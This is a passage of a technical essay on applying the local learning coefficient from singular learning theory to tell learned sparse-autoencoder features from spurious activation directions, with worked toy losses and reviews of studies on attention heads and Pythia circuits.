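# Using the local learning coefficient to tell learned features from spurious directions

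## What the local learning coefficient measures, and why apply it to features

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how tightly a loss function constrains a neural network's weights near a trained solution. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where different weights can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's coefficient to a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it at scale. The LLC may also be useful in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, where researchers have trouble distinguishing what a network learned to compute from patterns that their own tools extracted from its activity.

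A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A loss function scores how bad the outputs are, and training changes the weights to lower that score. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, so we can measure how far a layer's activations extend along a given direction in this activation space. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the input. Much of the difficulty in applying the LLC to features arises because the LLC is a property of weight space, while features are usually directions in activation space.

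### Learned features and spurious directions

Many interpretability researchers work from the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction *f*ⱼ, and an activation *x* is a sum Σ *a*ⱼ*f*ⱼ in which most of the coefficients *a*ⱼ are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to recover this sum. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of entries, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per nonzero entry. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and too many nonzero entries. The decoder's directions form a dictionary, and each direction is called a dictionary feature. Dictionaries can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 entries for one layer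 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, which is 32 entries for every dimension of the layer.

An SAE trains only on recorded activations, and its objective doesn't include the weights that produced them. It will therefore return a dictionary of the requested size whether or not the network does anything in particular to compute each direction. Here, a direction is spurious if it doesn't correspond to anything the network specifically learned to compute. The weights produce some value along every direction, including random ones, so a direction counts as learned only if training shaped some part of the network to produce that direction's values.

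The usual tests don't settle whether a feature is learned or spurious. Researchers check when a feature fires, for instance by having a language model describe the texts that activate it and then use the description to predict its activity on other texts. They also check how the feature affects the output, by ablating it (replacing its value with zero or its mean) or editing it. Korznikov and colleagues ran such tests on SAEs whose decoder directions they had drawn at random, then either frozen or kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the starting direction (1 means identical directions). In one comparison, the SAE with the 0.8 limit scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

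That result is a little less damning than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to learn. The fully frozen version, which is the cleaner control, matched the trained SAE at picking out a concept with a single entry (0.70 each at one sparsity setting). It did worse on causal editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against roughly 0.72 to 0.74. Random directions pass these tests worryingly often, though they do better on some than on others.

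Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 true directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of them active at a time. When all directions were equally frequent, three of four SAE designs explained around 67% of the variance, yet one of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them, so the failure isn't inherent to SAEs, but an SAE can reconstruct data well and still miss almost all the true directions. They present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

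A different control randomizes the network under study. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, and more so for the larger models, the interpretability scores were similar, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing. However, features from the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas those from trained networks grew less token-specific in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't establish that SAEs have found what trained networks learned, not that SAEs miss it.

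A feature's firing patterns and output effects don't describe the upstream weights that compute it. *Feature targeted LLC estimation distinguishes SAE features*, a July 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a localized, identifiable part of the weights should compute a real feature, and proposes the LLC as a way to measure this. The LLC is a reasonable candidate because it describes how much the weights can vary before something starts to change.

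### Volume near a solution

Write *w* for the full list of weights and L(*w*) for the population loss, meaning the loss averaged over the whole distribution of data and not just a finite training set. Let *w*\* be a local minimum. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the weights near *w*\* whose loss is less than L(*w*\*) + ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero the set usually shrinks towards nothing, and the LLC is the rate at which it does so. In the definition Lau and colleagues give,

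V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The local learning coefficient, λ, is always a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and when m = 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1. The constant c depends on factors such as the steepness of the basin and doesn't affect λ. With m = 1, doubling the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^λ. A low λ therefore means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, and many nearby weights do almost as well as *w*\*. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

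Four small losses show how this works. Let every weight range from −1 to 1, with the minimum at zero.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1.

If we keep both weights but the loss is w₁² alone, the low-loss set is a strip of width 2√ε running the full height of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. The weight w₂ adds nothing to λ because the loss does not depend on it.

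With a single weight and the loss w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4). That interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The loss w₁²·w₂² arises in a two-weight network that outputs w₁·w₂·x when the target is always zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. To find the area where the loss is at most ε, take the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. In the positive quadrant, w₂ can be as large as √ε/w₁ or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating this limit over w₁ from 0 to 1 gives an area of √ε·(1 − ½ log ε). The four quadrants together have area 4√ε + 2√ε·(−log ε), and the second term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

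| Loss | Low-loss volume | λ | m | Share of all weights at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁² (two weights) | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ (one weight) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁²·w₂² | 2√ε·(−log ε) + 4√ε | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The strip and the cross have the same exponent, but at this tolerance the cross has more than five times the volume because of its multiplicity. λ describes a limit, so the logarithm and the constants still affect the volume at any tolerance we can measure.

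When the loss is a plain sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who works on the theory at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of ten weights and eight squares, where two weights are free and λ = 4. Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which every weight matters in this quadratic way, so λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks aren't regular. If you scale up the weights into a ReLU unit (one that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) and scale down the weights out of it to match, the network computes the same function. Murfet considers that sort of symmetry uninteresting. The theory is useful because different solutions have different kinds of freedom, and λ varies from one to another.

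Harder losses need a change of coordinates that turns the loss near the minimum into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂) and so on, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates scales volume by another product of powers, u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂) and so on. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all the coordinates. For the disc, we can use w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the volume element picks up a factor |u|, so k = 1 and h = 1 for the coordinate u, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. A theorem of algebraic geometry guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but they can be hard to find. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that finding exact values generally requires mathematics specific to each model, and proves upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. For large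 networks, people estimate λ by sampling weights near *w*\*.

Counting flat directions can give the wrong λ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at *w*\*, and a zero eigenvalue marks a direction without curvature. Half the number of nonzero eigenvalues equals λ for any sum of squares, but not for w⁴. The second derivative of w⁴ is 0 at zero, so the count adds nothing for w, as if the loss did not depend on it. Its true contribution is 1/4, midway between 0 for a free weight and 1/2 for a quadratic one. The two-weight losses w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ therefore have identical Hessians at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 3/4. For w₁²·w₂², all the second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the count gives 0, although λ is 1/2.

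It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that earlier LLC estimates seemed at best to rank networks correctly in a few test cases, and that counting zero eigenvalues can often do that too. The authors agreed that the two methods were worth comparing.

### What a Bayesian learner prefers

The coefficient matters in Watanabe's theory because it governs how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among solutions. Such a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and revises it as data arrive. For a small region around *w*\*, the free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−n·Lₙ(*w*)) over the region, weighted by the learner's prior. Here n is the number of data points and Lₙ the average loss on them. The lower the free energy, the more probability the region receives. For large n,

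Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(*w*\*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n.

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has λ = 50 and another has λ = 40 but a loss that is 0.001 higher. At 10,000 data points, the second solution's loss term is 10 higher but its complexity term is about 92 lower, so it has nearly all the probability. At a million points, its loss term is 1,000 higher and its complexity term is only about 138 lower. The first solution becomes more probable at around 117,000 points. Murfet describes learning in singular models as a series of such jumps, each to a more accurate but more complex solution.

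The Laplace approximation, an older formula, has a similar form, but with half the number of weights in place of λ and an added term for the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. If the Hessian has even one zero eigenvalue, its determinant is zero and the logarithm is infinite. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) presents the free energy formula as a generalization of Laplace's that still holds when minima are degenerate.

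Two cautions apply when extending this result to features. First, it concerns Bayesian learning, but practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ affects the outcome there too, but they haven't proved it. Second, λ measures complexity for a particular model, which may have little to do with how complicated the task is. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight that outputs w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function gets λ = 1/2 and the lookup table gets λ = 1/16, because the weight can vary far more near zero without changing the output much. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it shows that we can't tell from λ alone whether a computation is sophisticated or trivial.

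### A direction has no coefficient of its own

Each of these calculations needed a model, a loss and a point in weight space. A dictionary feature is a vector in activation space, so it provides none of these. The LLC also depends on which loss is chosen. In the table, the same two weights at the same point have λ = 1 under one loss and 1/2 under another. "The LLC of a feature" is therefore undefined until someone defines a loss from the feature.

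*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) already replaces the training loss in a similar volume measure with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The measure can then be applied to networks that haven't reached a minimum of their training loss. This matters for language models because developers rarely train them to convergence. A loss built for one feature can avoid the same problem by penalizing any change in the feature's value from its value at the trained weights. This loss is exactly zero at the trained weights, so they are a minimum by construction.

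## Restricting the coefficient to one component or one kind of data

Besides changing the loss, one can aim the LLC at part of what a network does by limiting which weights may vary or by computing the loss on different data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined both restrictions and used these refined LLCs to track the parts of a small language model through training. Their results suggest that LLC estimates can separate parts of a network that do different jobs. They didn't attempt the harder problem of separating learned parts from meaningless ones.

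### Freezing the other weights

Take one component of a network, such as a single attention head, and let V be its weights. Freeze all the other weights at their trained values. Then choose a data distribution q′, which may be the training data or something narrower, such as computer code, and compute the loss on that. The low-loss set now contains only settings of V, namely those close to the trained ones whose loss on q′ differs from the trained loss by less than ε. Writing vol(ε) for the volume of this set, Wang and colleagues define the refined LLC as

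λ(V, q′) = −log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0.

This is the same exponent as before, since halving ε still divides the volume by 2^λ. The LLC is weight-refined if only the component's weights vary and data-refined if the data differ from the training data. It can be both.

Researchers estimate an ordinary LLC by sampling weights near the trained ones with noisy gradient steps, then multiplying the average rise in loss by a constant, nβ. For the refined version, the sampler projects each step onto V, discarding any part that would move a weight outside the component. It also draws its batches from q′, for both the steps and the average loss. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 draws per estimate, with nβ = 30 and a localization strength of 200.

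The definition assumes that the trained weights are a minimum of the loss on q′. A network trained on general text may not be at a minimum of the loss on code, and Wang and colleagues know of no clear way to check. They trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

Freezing weights can also change the coefficient in ways that are easy to miss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) discusses three small losses in which each "component" is a single weight.

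| Loss near the minimum | λ, both weights vary | λ, only u varies | λ, only v varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (v + u²)² | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| u²·v² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the pair has one free direction. Freezing either weight removes that freedom, and the other weight alone then has the same coefficient as the pair. In the second row, freezing v at zero leaves the loss u⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4.

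The third loss arises when a network outputs a + b − ab and training ends at a = b = 1, with u and v measuring the distances of a and b from 1. As long as one weight stays at 1, the output is 1 for any value of the other. Each weight's own coefficient is therefore 0 by convention, yet setting both weights to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. So the coefficients of the components needn't add up to the coefficient of the whole, and a component can have a coefficient of 0 because another component compensates for changes to it.

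### Sixteen attention heads

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, about 3 million weights and none of the MLP layers that most language models have. An attention head gives each earlier token a share of attention and copies information from the tokens with the largest shares, which helps the network predict the next token. They trained the network for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, using a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

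Testing the refined LLC required independent evidence of what each head did. Attention patterns provided this evidence for some heads. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and another attends to the current one. Two in the second layer are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head helps predict "B".

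For the remaining eleven heads, they replaced each head's output with its mean and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program then checked whether each prediction fitted a known pattern, such as a closing bracket or a set phrase. They classified all eleven as "multigram" heads, which help to predict common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, like "prevent … from". The evidence is stronger for some labels than for others. Matching brackets and similar pairs explained 98% of the affected predictions for head 1:5 (layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero), but only 23.4% for head 0:7, which they gave the same label after manual inspection.

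Wang and colleagues then estimated the weight-refined LLC of every head at checkpoints throughout training. The curves started out similar and gradually diverged, and heads of the same type tended to have curves of the same shape. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by head type. In the second layer, four clustering methods consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs, and one pair was the two heads that specialize in brackets and similar constructions. In the first layer, however, the order in which heads split off depended on the algorithm.

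This is encouraging, but each layer had only eight curves. The usual scores for cluster quality didn't work well with so few, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. A better test is whether the clusters carry over to new networks. They trained three more networks from different random starting points and sorted the new heads using the clusters from the first. Most heads landed in the right group, but in one network a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token head, and in another the current-token head didn't stand out at all.

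### Changing the data

Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would score higher on code than on general text, because code often repeats variable names and syntax, and that heads for phrases uncommon in code would score lower. Both predictions held. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical weight-refined LLCs by the end of training, but on code data 1:6 scored well above 1:7.

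They then ablated each head and read the predictions that got worse. For head 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters, which fits a partial specialization in code. The curve on code also peaked several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. To check the timing, they measured how much better the network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses context. When they ablated 1:7, this ability appeared at about the time 1:6's curve peaked, and when they ablated 1:6, it appeared at about the time 1:7's did. The refined LLC thus led to a specific claim about two similar-looking heads, which an independent method supported.

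Data refinement also led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described before. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple phrases, and used its predictions in place of real text as the target. A head's LLC on this target reflects how much the head contributes to predicting simple phrases. Partway through training, the LLC began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer while still rising for those in the second. This suggested that the first-layer heads were contributing less to predicting simple phrases and starting to pass information to the second layer.

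Several checks supported this:

- At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mostly hurt the completion of words such as "transient" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training, it hurt bracket matching instead, which is also what head 1:5 does.
- A composition score, which measures how far a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to, rose between the multigram heads of the two layers at around the same time.
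- Path patching isolated the connection between the two layers. Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded the output of head 1:5, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. Predictions of nested brackets got worse from the point in training at which they expected the change. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

Jesse Hoogland, a co-author of the study, described this process to Filan in another AXRP interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. He said the falling LLC was the kind of observation that "can set you off", but the team still needed ablations and composition scores to show that the heads worked together, and didn't yet fully understand the model.

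### What cheaper measures find

The extra work of estimating an LLC would be hard to justify if ablations or second derivatives gave the same information. Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with both, and the results are mixed.

The trace of the Hessian adds up the loss's curvature over all the weights. It takes about as much compute as the LLC and has fewer settings to tune. It showed two of the changes between training stages, but not the one after which the LLC of the whole network begins to fall. When computed for single heads, it partly distinguished the types of head, though the curve for induction head 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head. On code, it was too noisy to interpret.

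They also tried to estimate the Hessian's rank, which is its number of nonzero eigenvalues. Half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC, and this test is close to the comparison the LessWrong commenter wanted. The eigenvalues had no clear gap to show which ones to treat as zero, so the researchers set the threshold arbitrarily. Two ways of setting it gave different curves, and neither showed the known stages of training. They didn't try the rank on single heads. An overview of their appendices describes the LLC as consistently better than these Hessian measures. That seems too strong, since they call the rank results inconclusive.

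Wang and colleagues got better results from ablations, in which they replaced each head's output with zero, with its mean, or with its output on a different text, and recorded the rise in loss. The last method separated the head types most clearly, and it ordered the heads at the end of training almost exactly as the refined LLC did. Ablations also showed that head 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, which was largely not visible in its LLC curve. The LLC was better at distinguishing induction head 1:6 and the current-token head. For a single snapshot of a trained network, an ablation may rank the heads in much the same way with less computation.

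### Complexity is not genuineness

In the second layer, the heads with low refined LLCs did things that a short rule can describe, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket. The heads with high values had memorized many phrases, and a multigram head's final value correlated with the number of distinct phrases the researchers counted for it. This makes sense if the LLC measures complexity, because specifying a long list of phrases takes more information than specifying a rule.

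This is a problem for using the LLC to test whether structure is real, because all these heads learned something. Induction heads are among the best-understood structures in language models, yet a rule that treated high values as a sign of genuine structure would rank them below a head that learned stock phrases. Reversing the rule wouldn't help, since the phrases are learned too. The Bayesian preference for a low LLC doesn't settle the matter either. Wang and Murfet, two of the same researchers, describe it in *Patterning* (2026) as choosing among algorithms with equal loss, so it doesn't tell us whether a given pattern corresponds to an algorithm at all.

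The LLC doesn't measure importance either. Ji and colleagues consider a model with one weight, trained to the value 1, that outputs the weight times a constant s, plus random noise. The coefficient is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting the weight to zero changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of s²/2, which can be arbitrarily small or large.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues relied on curves. They write that they couldn't have confidently grouped the heads without seeing how the values changed over training. A dictionary feature usually comes from an SAE trained on the finished network, so getting the same curves would require measuring its direction at earlier checkpoints, where the direction may have a different meaning or none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that most of the evidence from LLC curves is retrospective,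 because researchers match changes in a curve to events they already know about, and that nobody has yet shown that a curve can predict such an event. Hoogland told Filan that one can also study a single snapshot by varying the data, but in his team's experiment the code data was most informative when combined with the curves.

### A larger model with a known circuit

More recent work has applied the LLC to much larger language models, but according to Ji and colleagues it measured either whole models or components whose functions nobody had established independently. They therefore began by finding a circuit without using the LLC, choosing the one Pythia-1B uses to predict closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. Using ablations and other interventions, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) as this circuit.

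They then estimated a weight-refined LLC for every component. They used the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions as the loss, so that the trained weights are an exact minimum. They didn't rely on SGLD for this comparison, because at standard settings it moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed. On the bracket strings, components with higher estimates tended to have larger effects when ablated, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

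On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads. This test used only 177 predictions, against 5,493 for the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues hadn't established that the same circuit operates in natural text. The result also depended on how they let the weights vary. The main analysis scaled the variation to the typical size of each group of weights. When they let all weights vary by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The overall correlation was positive in all four cases, but it is hard to interpret because it changes so much with how the variation is scaled.

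It is also unclear how much the LLC added beyond the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature, because the two ranked components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. We should expect this close to the trained weights, where the loss is almost exactly quadratic. These estimates therefore hardly benefited from the LLC's advantage in directions where the loss grows like w⁴.

Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in the effect of ablating it; the median correlation was 0.51. Replacing the component's own ablation curve with the median curve for all components gave 0.50, so much of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. Every component's Fisher trace also fell, by a median factor of 9.4, before rising again late in training. A component can therefore be more tightly constrained early in training than later, when the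 model is better at the task.

The eight heads in Pythia's first layer behave somewhat like the (u + v)² example. They can partly replace one another, so ablating them one at a time badly underestimates how much the group matters, compared with ablating all eight together. Estimating the LLC one head at a time slightly overestimates how constrained the group is. The separate estimates added up to 4.14, while the joint estimate was 3.90.

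### Why a direction is not a component

To restrict the coefficient to a head or an MLP, we can vary its weights and freeze the rest, but a direction in activation space has no weights of its own. The value along it depends on the embedding and on all the earlier heads and MLPs that write to it, and each of these also writes to many other directions.

One could try to assign weights to a direction by taking the part of a layer's output matrix that writes along it. This part is the same size for every direction, including a random one. It also leaves out the earlier weights that determine which inputs give the direction a large value, and we would most want to examine those weights if we suspected that the network had learned to compute the direction.

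Ji and colleagues show that any change to a component's weights affects the predictions exactly as some change to its output would. But a change to the output may not match any change to the weights, because a single weight change would have to produce the right change in output on every input at once. For example, ablating an output by setting it to zero or to its mean may not correspond to any small change in the weights. Ablation therefore can't show whether the earlier weights are tuned to produce a direction, which is what the feature-targeted LLC tries to measure.

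## Aiming the coefficient at a single direction

One can measure how tightly the earlier weights constrain a direction by leaving every weight free and changing the loss so that it rises only when something about that direction changes. Lidor Banuel Dabbah and Aviel Boag (2024) defined three such losses in their LessWrong post *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, and they call the resulting coefficients feature-targeted LLCs.

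They wanted to test whether a localized part of the weights computes a feature, which SAE training and ablations do not establish. A measure that depends only on the computation before the layer would be independent of both, so agreement among the three would be some evidence that they all identify the same thing.

### Three losses for one direction

Let u be a unit vector in a layer's activation space. Let f(*w*, *x*) be the scalar projection of the layer's activation onto u when a network with weights *w* receives the input *x*. A language model has one such value for each token.

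The functional LLC treats f as if it were the whole model. Its loss is the average of (f(*w*, *x*) − f(*w*\*, *x*))² over the data. Only the embedding and the heads and MLPs before the layer affect f, so only changes to their weights can raise this loss. The loss is zero at the trained weights *w*\*, so they are an exact minimum even if training stopped early. The functional LLC therefore measures how little freedom the earlier weights have to change while the direction keeps its value on every input.

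Banuel Dabbah and Boag also take the coefficient to measure how localized the feature's computation is, but the connection is indirect. If f is w·x, the coefficient is 1/2. If f is (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀)·x, the computation involves a hundred weights, but the coefficient is still 1/2 because only their sum has to stay the same. The LLC measures how strongly the weights are constrained, not where in the network those constraints are.

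The behavioral LLC also takes the output into account. For each input:

1. Run the network with the changed weights *w* and record the value f(*w*, *x*).
2. Run the network with its trained weights as far as the chosen layer.
3. Add a multiple of u to the activation so that its value along u becomes f(*w*, *x*).
4. Finish the run with the trained weights, and compare the predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence.

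The later layers keep their trained weights, so again only changes to the earlier weights can raise the loss. But the later layers now determine how much each change in f affects the loss. The loss is zero at *w*\* and can't be negative, so the trained weights are an exact minimum here too. Unlike the functional LLC, the behavioral LLC measures how tightly the earlier weights are constrained when only the changes in f that alter the predictions count.

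Step 3 differs from the usual way of intervening on a dictionary feature, which changes one entry in the SAE's list and leaves the others fixed. Dictionary directions aren't perpendicular, so if two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding one unit of the first also raises the value along the second by 0.3. Banuel Dabbah and Boag accept this side effect because they want to analyze a direction without knowing the rest of the dictionary. They can then treat a random direction, which belongs to no dictionary, in exactly the same way.

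The natural LLC uses the same four steps but scores the predictions with the original training loss, shifted to be zero at *w*\*. It measures how tightly the earlier weights are constrained when counting only changes in f that make the model worse at its task. Banuel Dabbah and Boag point out that this requires the original network to be at a minimum of this loss, which they don't expect of large models. They thought estimation might work anyway, since changes that improve a well-trained model are hard to find, but they left this version out of their experiments.

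Even a fully trained network may not be at a minimum of the natural loss. Suppose a single weight w sets two activations, a₁ = w and a₂ = w, and the training loss is (a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ + 1)². Training ends at w = 0, because any change that lowers one term raises the other by more. But only a₁ changes in the natural loss for a₁, so raising w lowers that loss. This problem doesn't arise if the network's predictions are perfect, since no change to the output can then lower the loss.

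A small network shows how the three versions can disagree. It has two activations, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and its output is v times the first activation, so it never uses the second. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and mean square 1. The target is x₁, but training stopped early, at w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = 1 and v = 1. With squared error as the measure of difference between outputs, the losses are:

| Version | Loss for the first activation | λ | Loss for the second activation | λ |
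|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | (w₁ − 0.9)² | 1/2 | (w₂ − 1)² | 1/2 |
| Behavioral | (w₁ − 0.9)² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural | (w₁ − 1)² − 0.01 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The functional version gives the unused activation the same coefficient as the used one. Whether that is a fault depends on what "learned" means. If training shaped the weights behind a direction, the functional LLC may detect this even when the output no longer depends on the direction, whereas an ablation would miss it. The weight v doesn't appear in any of the six losses. In the natural version, raising w₁ from 0.9 improves the output, so the low-loss set never shrinks to nothing.

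Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives a rule for comparing such losses. If one loss is at most a constant multiple of another near the trained weights, the first loss's coefficient can't be higher than the second's. When f changes slightly, the KL divergence in a smooth network grows at most like the square of that change. So for the same f, the behavioral LLC can't exceed the functional one. Published estimates don't have to satisfy this bound, because Banuel Dabbah and Boag didn't use the same f for both.

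The behavioral and natural versions are harder to rank. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed a behavioral loss for whole networks, which penalizes any change in the output. One of their reasons is that two networks can have the same average training loss but do well on different inputs, and they don't want to treat such networks as equivalent. They conclude that the behavioral coefficient is always at least as high as the training-loss coefficient, but this can fail when the network can't fit its target. If a model with one weight outputs −w² and the target is 1, the training loss is (1 + w²)², which rises by about 2w² from its minimum, while the behavioral loss is w⁴. The training-loss coefficient is then 1/2 and the behavioral coefficient is 1/4.

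### Counting only large values

For the functional LLC, Banuel Dabbah and Boag set the projection to zero wherever it fell below one standard deviation of the direction's own values. The behavioral version had no threshold.

The superposition hypothesis offers a reason for this. If feature directions overlap, the value along one of them includes small contributions from other features, even when its own feature is absent. A threshold removes most of these contributions. Banuel Dabbah and Boag wanted a rule that doesn't depend on an SAE's learned settings for deciding when a feature is active, because a random direction has no such settings. They didn't try to find the best threshold.

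The threshold is σ above zero, regardless of the direction's mean. If the values follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 16% of them exceed the threshold. That share rises to half if the curve is centered on σ and falls to about 2% if it is centered on −σ. Two directions can therefore differ in how many values count towards the loss for reasons unrelated to how the network computes them.

With a finite dataset and a fixed threshold, a small enough change in the weights moves no value across the threshold, unless some value lies exactly on it. Values below the threshold stay at zero and add nothing to the loss. The coefficient λ is therefore the same as if we dropped the threshold and kept only the inputs and tokens on which the direction's value is above it. In effect, each direction gets its own data-refined LLC. This holds only in the limit of tiny changes, because larger ones push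 values across the threshold.

One commenter on the post asked whether features that merely detect an input token would have low coefficients, since no earlier circuit has to compute them. The simplest case is a layer that looks up a separate list of weights for each of 1,000 equally common tokens. The value along u for a given token depends only on that token's weights, so keeping it fixed adds 1/2 to λ. Without a threshold, every direction has λ = 500. With the threshold, a direction that exceeds σ for a single token has λ = 1/2, the kind of low coefficient the commenter asked about. A random direction whose values follow a bell curve around zero exceeds σ for about 160 tokens, so its λ is about 80. But a direction with the value 1 for 300 tokens and 0 for the rest has λ = 150. In this example, whether a feature scores above or below a random direction depends only on how many tokens activate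 it.

### Should features score higher or lower?

Banuel Dabbah and Boag expected the functional LLC of features to differ from that of other directions, but the argument in their post left open which would be higher. In their experiment on GPT-2 small, features scored higher. A commenter called Lucius replied that he wouldn't necessarily have expected this. A random direction is likely to be a sum of many features that different circuits compute. Breaking any one of those circuits may change the direction's value, whereas a real feature may depend on a single circuit. On this view, the random direction is harder to preserve, so it should have the higher coefficient.

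Banuel Dabbah agreed that the answer wasn't obvious, and wrote that he and Boag hadn't been sure what to expect. He also described a way the layer could work that would give the opposite result. Suppose a layer's activation consists of many directions, each with a circuit that computes its own thresholded feature. Correlated features would then influence the value along any direction, an effect he called "background noise". A random direction's coefficient would come only from this background, while a feature's would be higher because its dedicated circuit also contributes.

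He took the experiment as some evidence for this second picture but said the question needed more research. He also noted that they had measured a layer near the end of the network, which may have affected the values. The evidence would be stronger if they had committed to the picture beforehand, because they could have explained a result in either direction. The background picture also doesn't explain why a random direction, which overlaps with many features, shouldn't inherit the constraints of all their circuits.

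### Two cases worked out by hand

Lucius also asked whether anyone had tried toy settings where one could calculate by hand how much the coefficients of two directions should differ. The calculations below use published rules but don't come from the post or any other source. They concern the functional LLC without a threshold.

**Separate circuits.** Suppose a layer has two activations, w₁·w₂·x₁ and w₃·x₂, where the trained weights are all nonzero and the inputs are again independent with mean 0 and mean square 1. The value along a direction (u₁, u₂) is u₁·w₁·w₂·x₁ + u₂·w₃·x₂. Let p be the change in the product w₁·w₂ from its trained value, and q the change in w₃. The functional loss is the average of (u₁·p·x₁ + u₂·q·x₂)². Because the inputs are independent, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

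u₁²·p² + u₂²·q².

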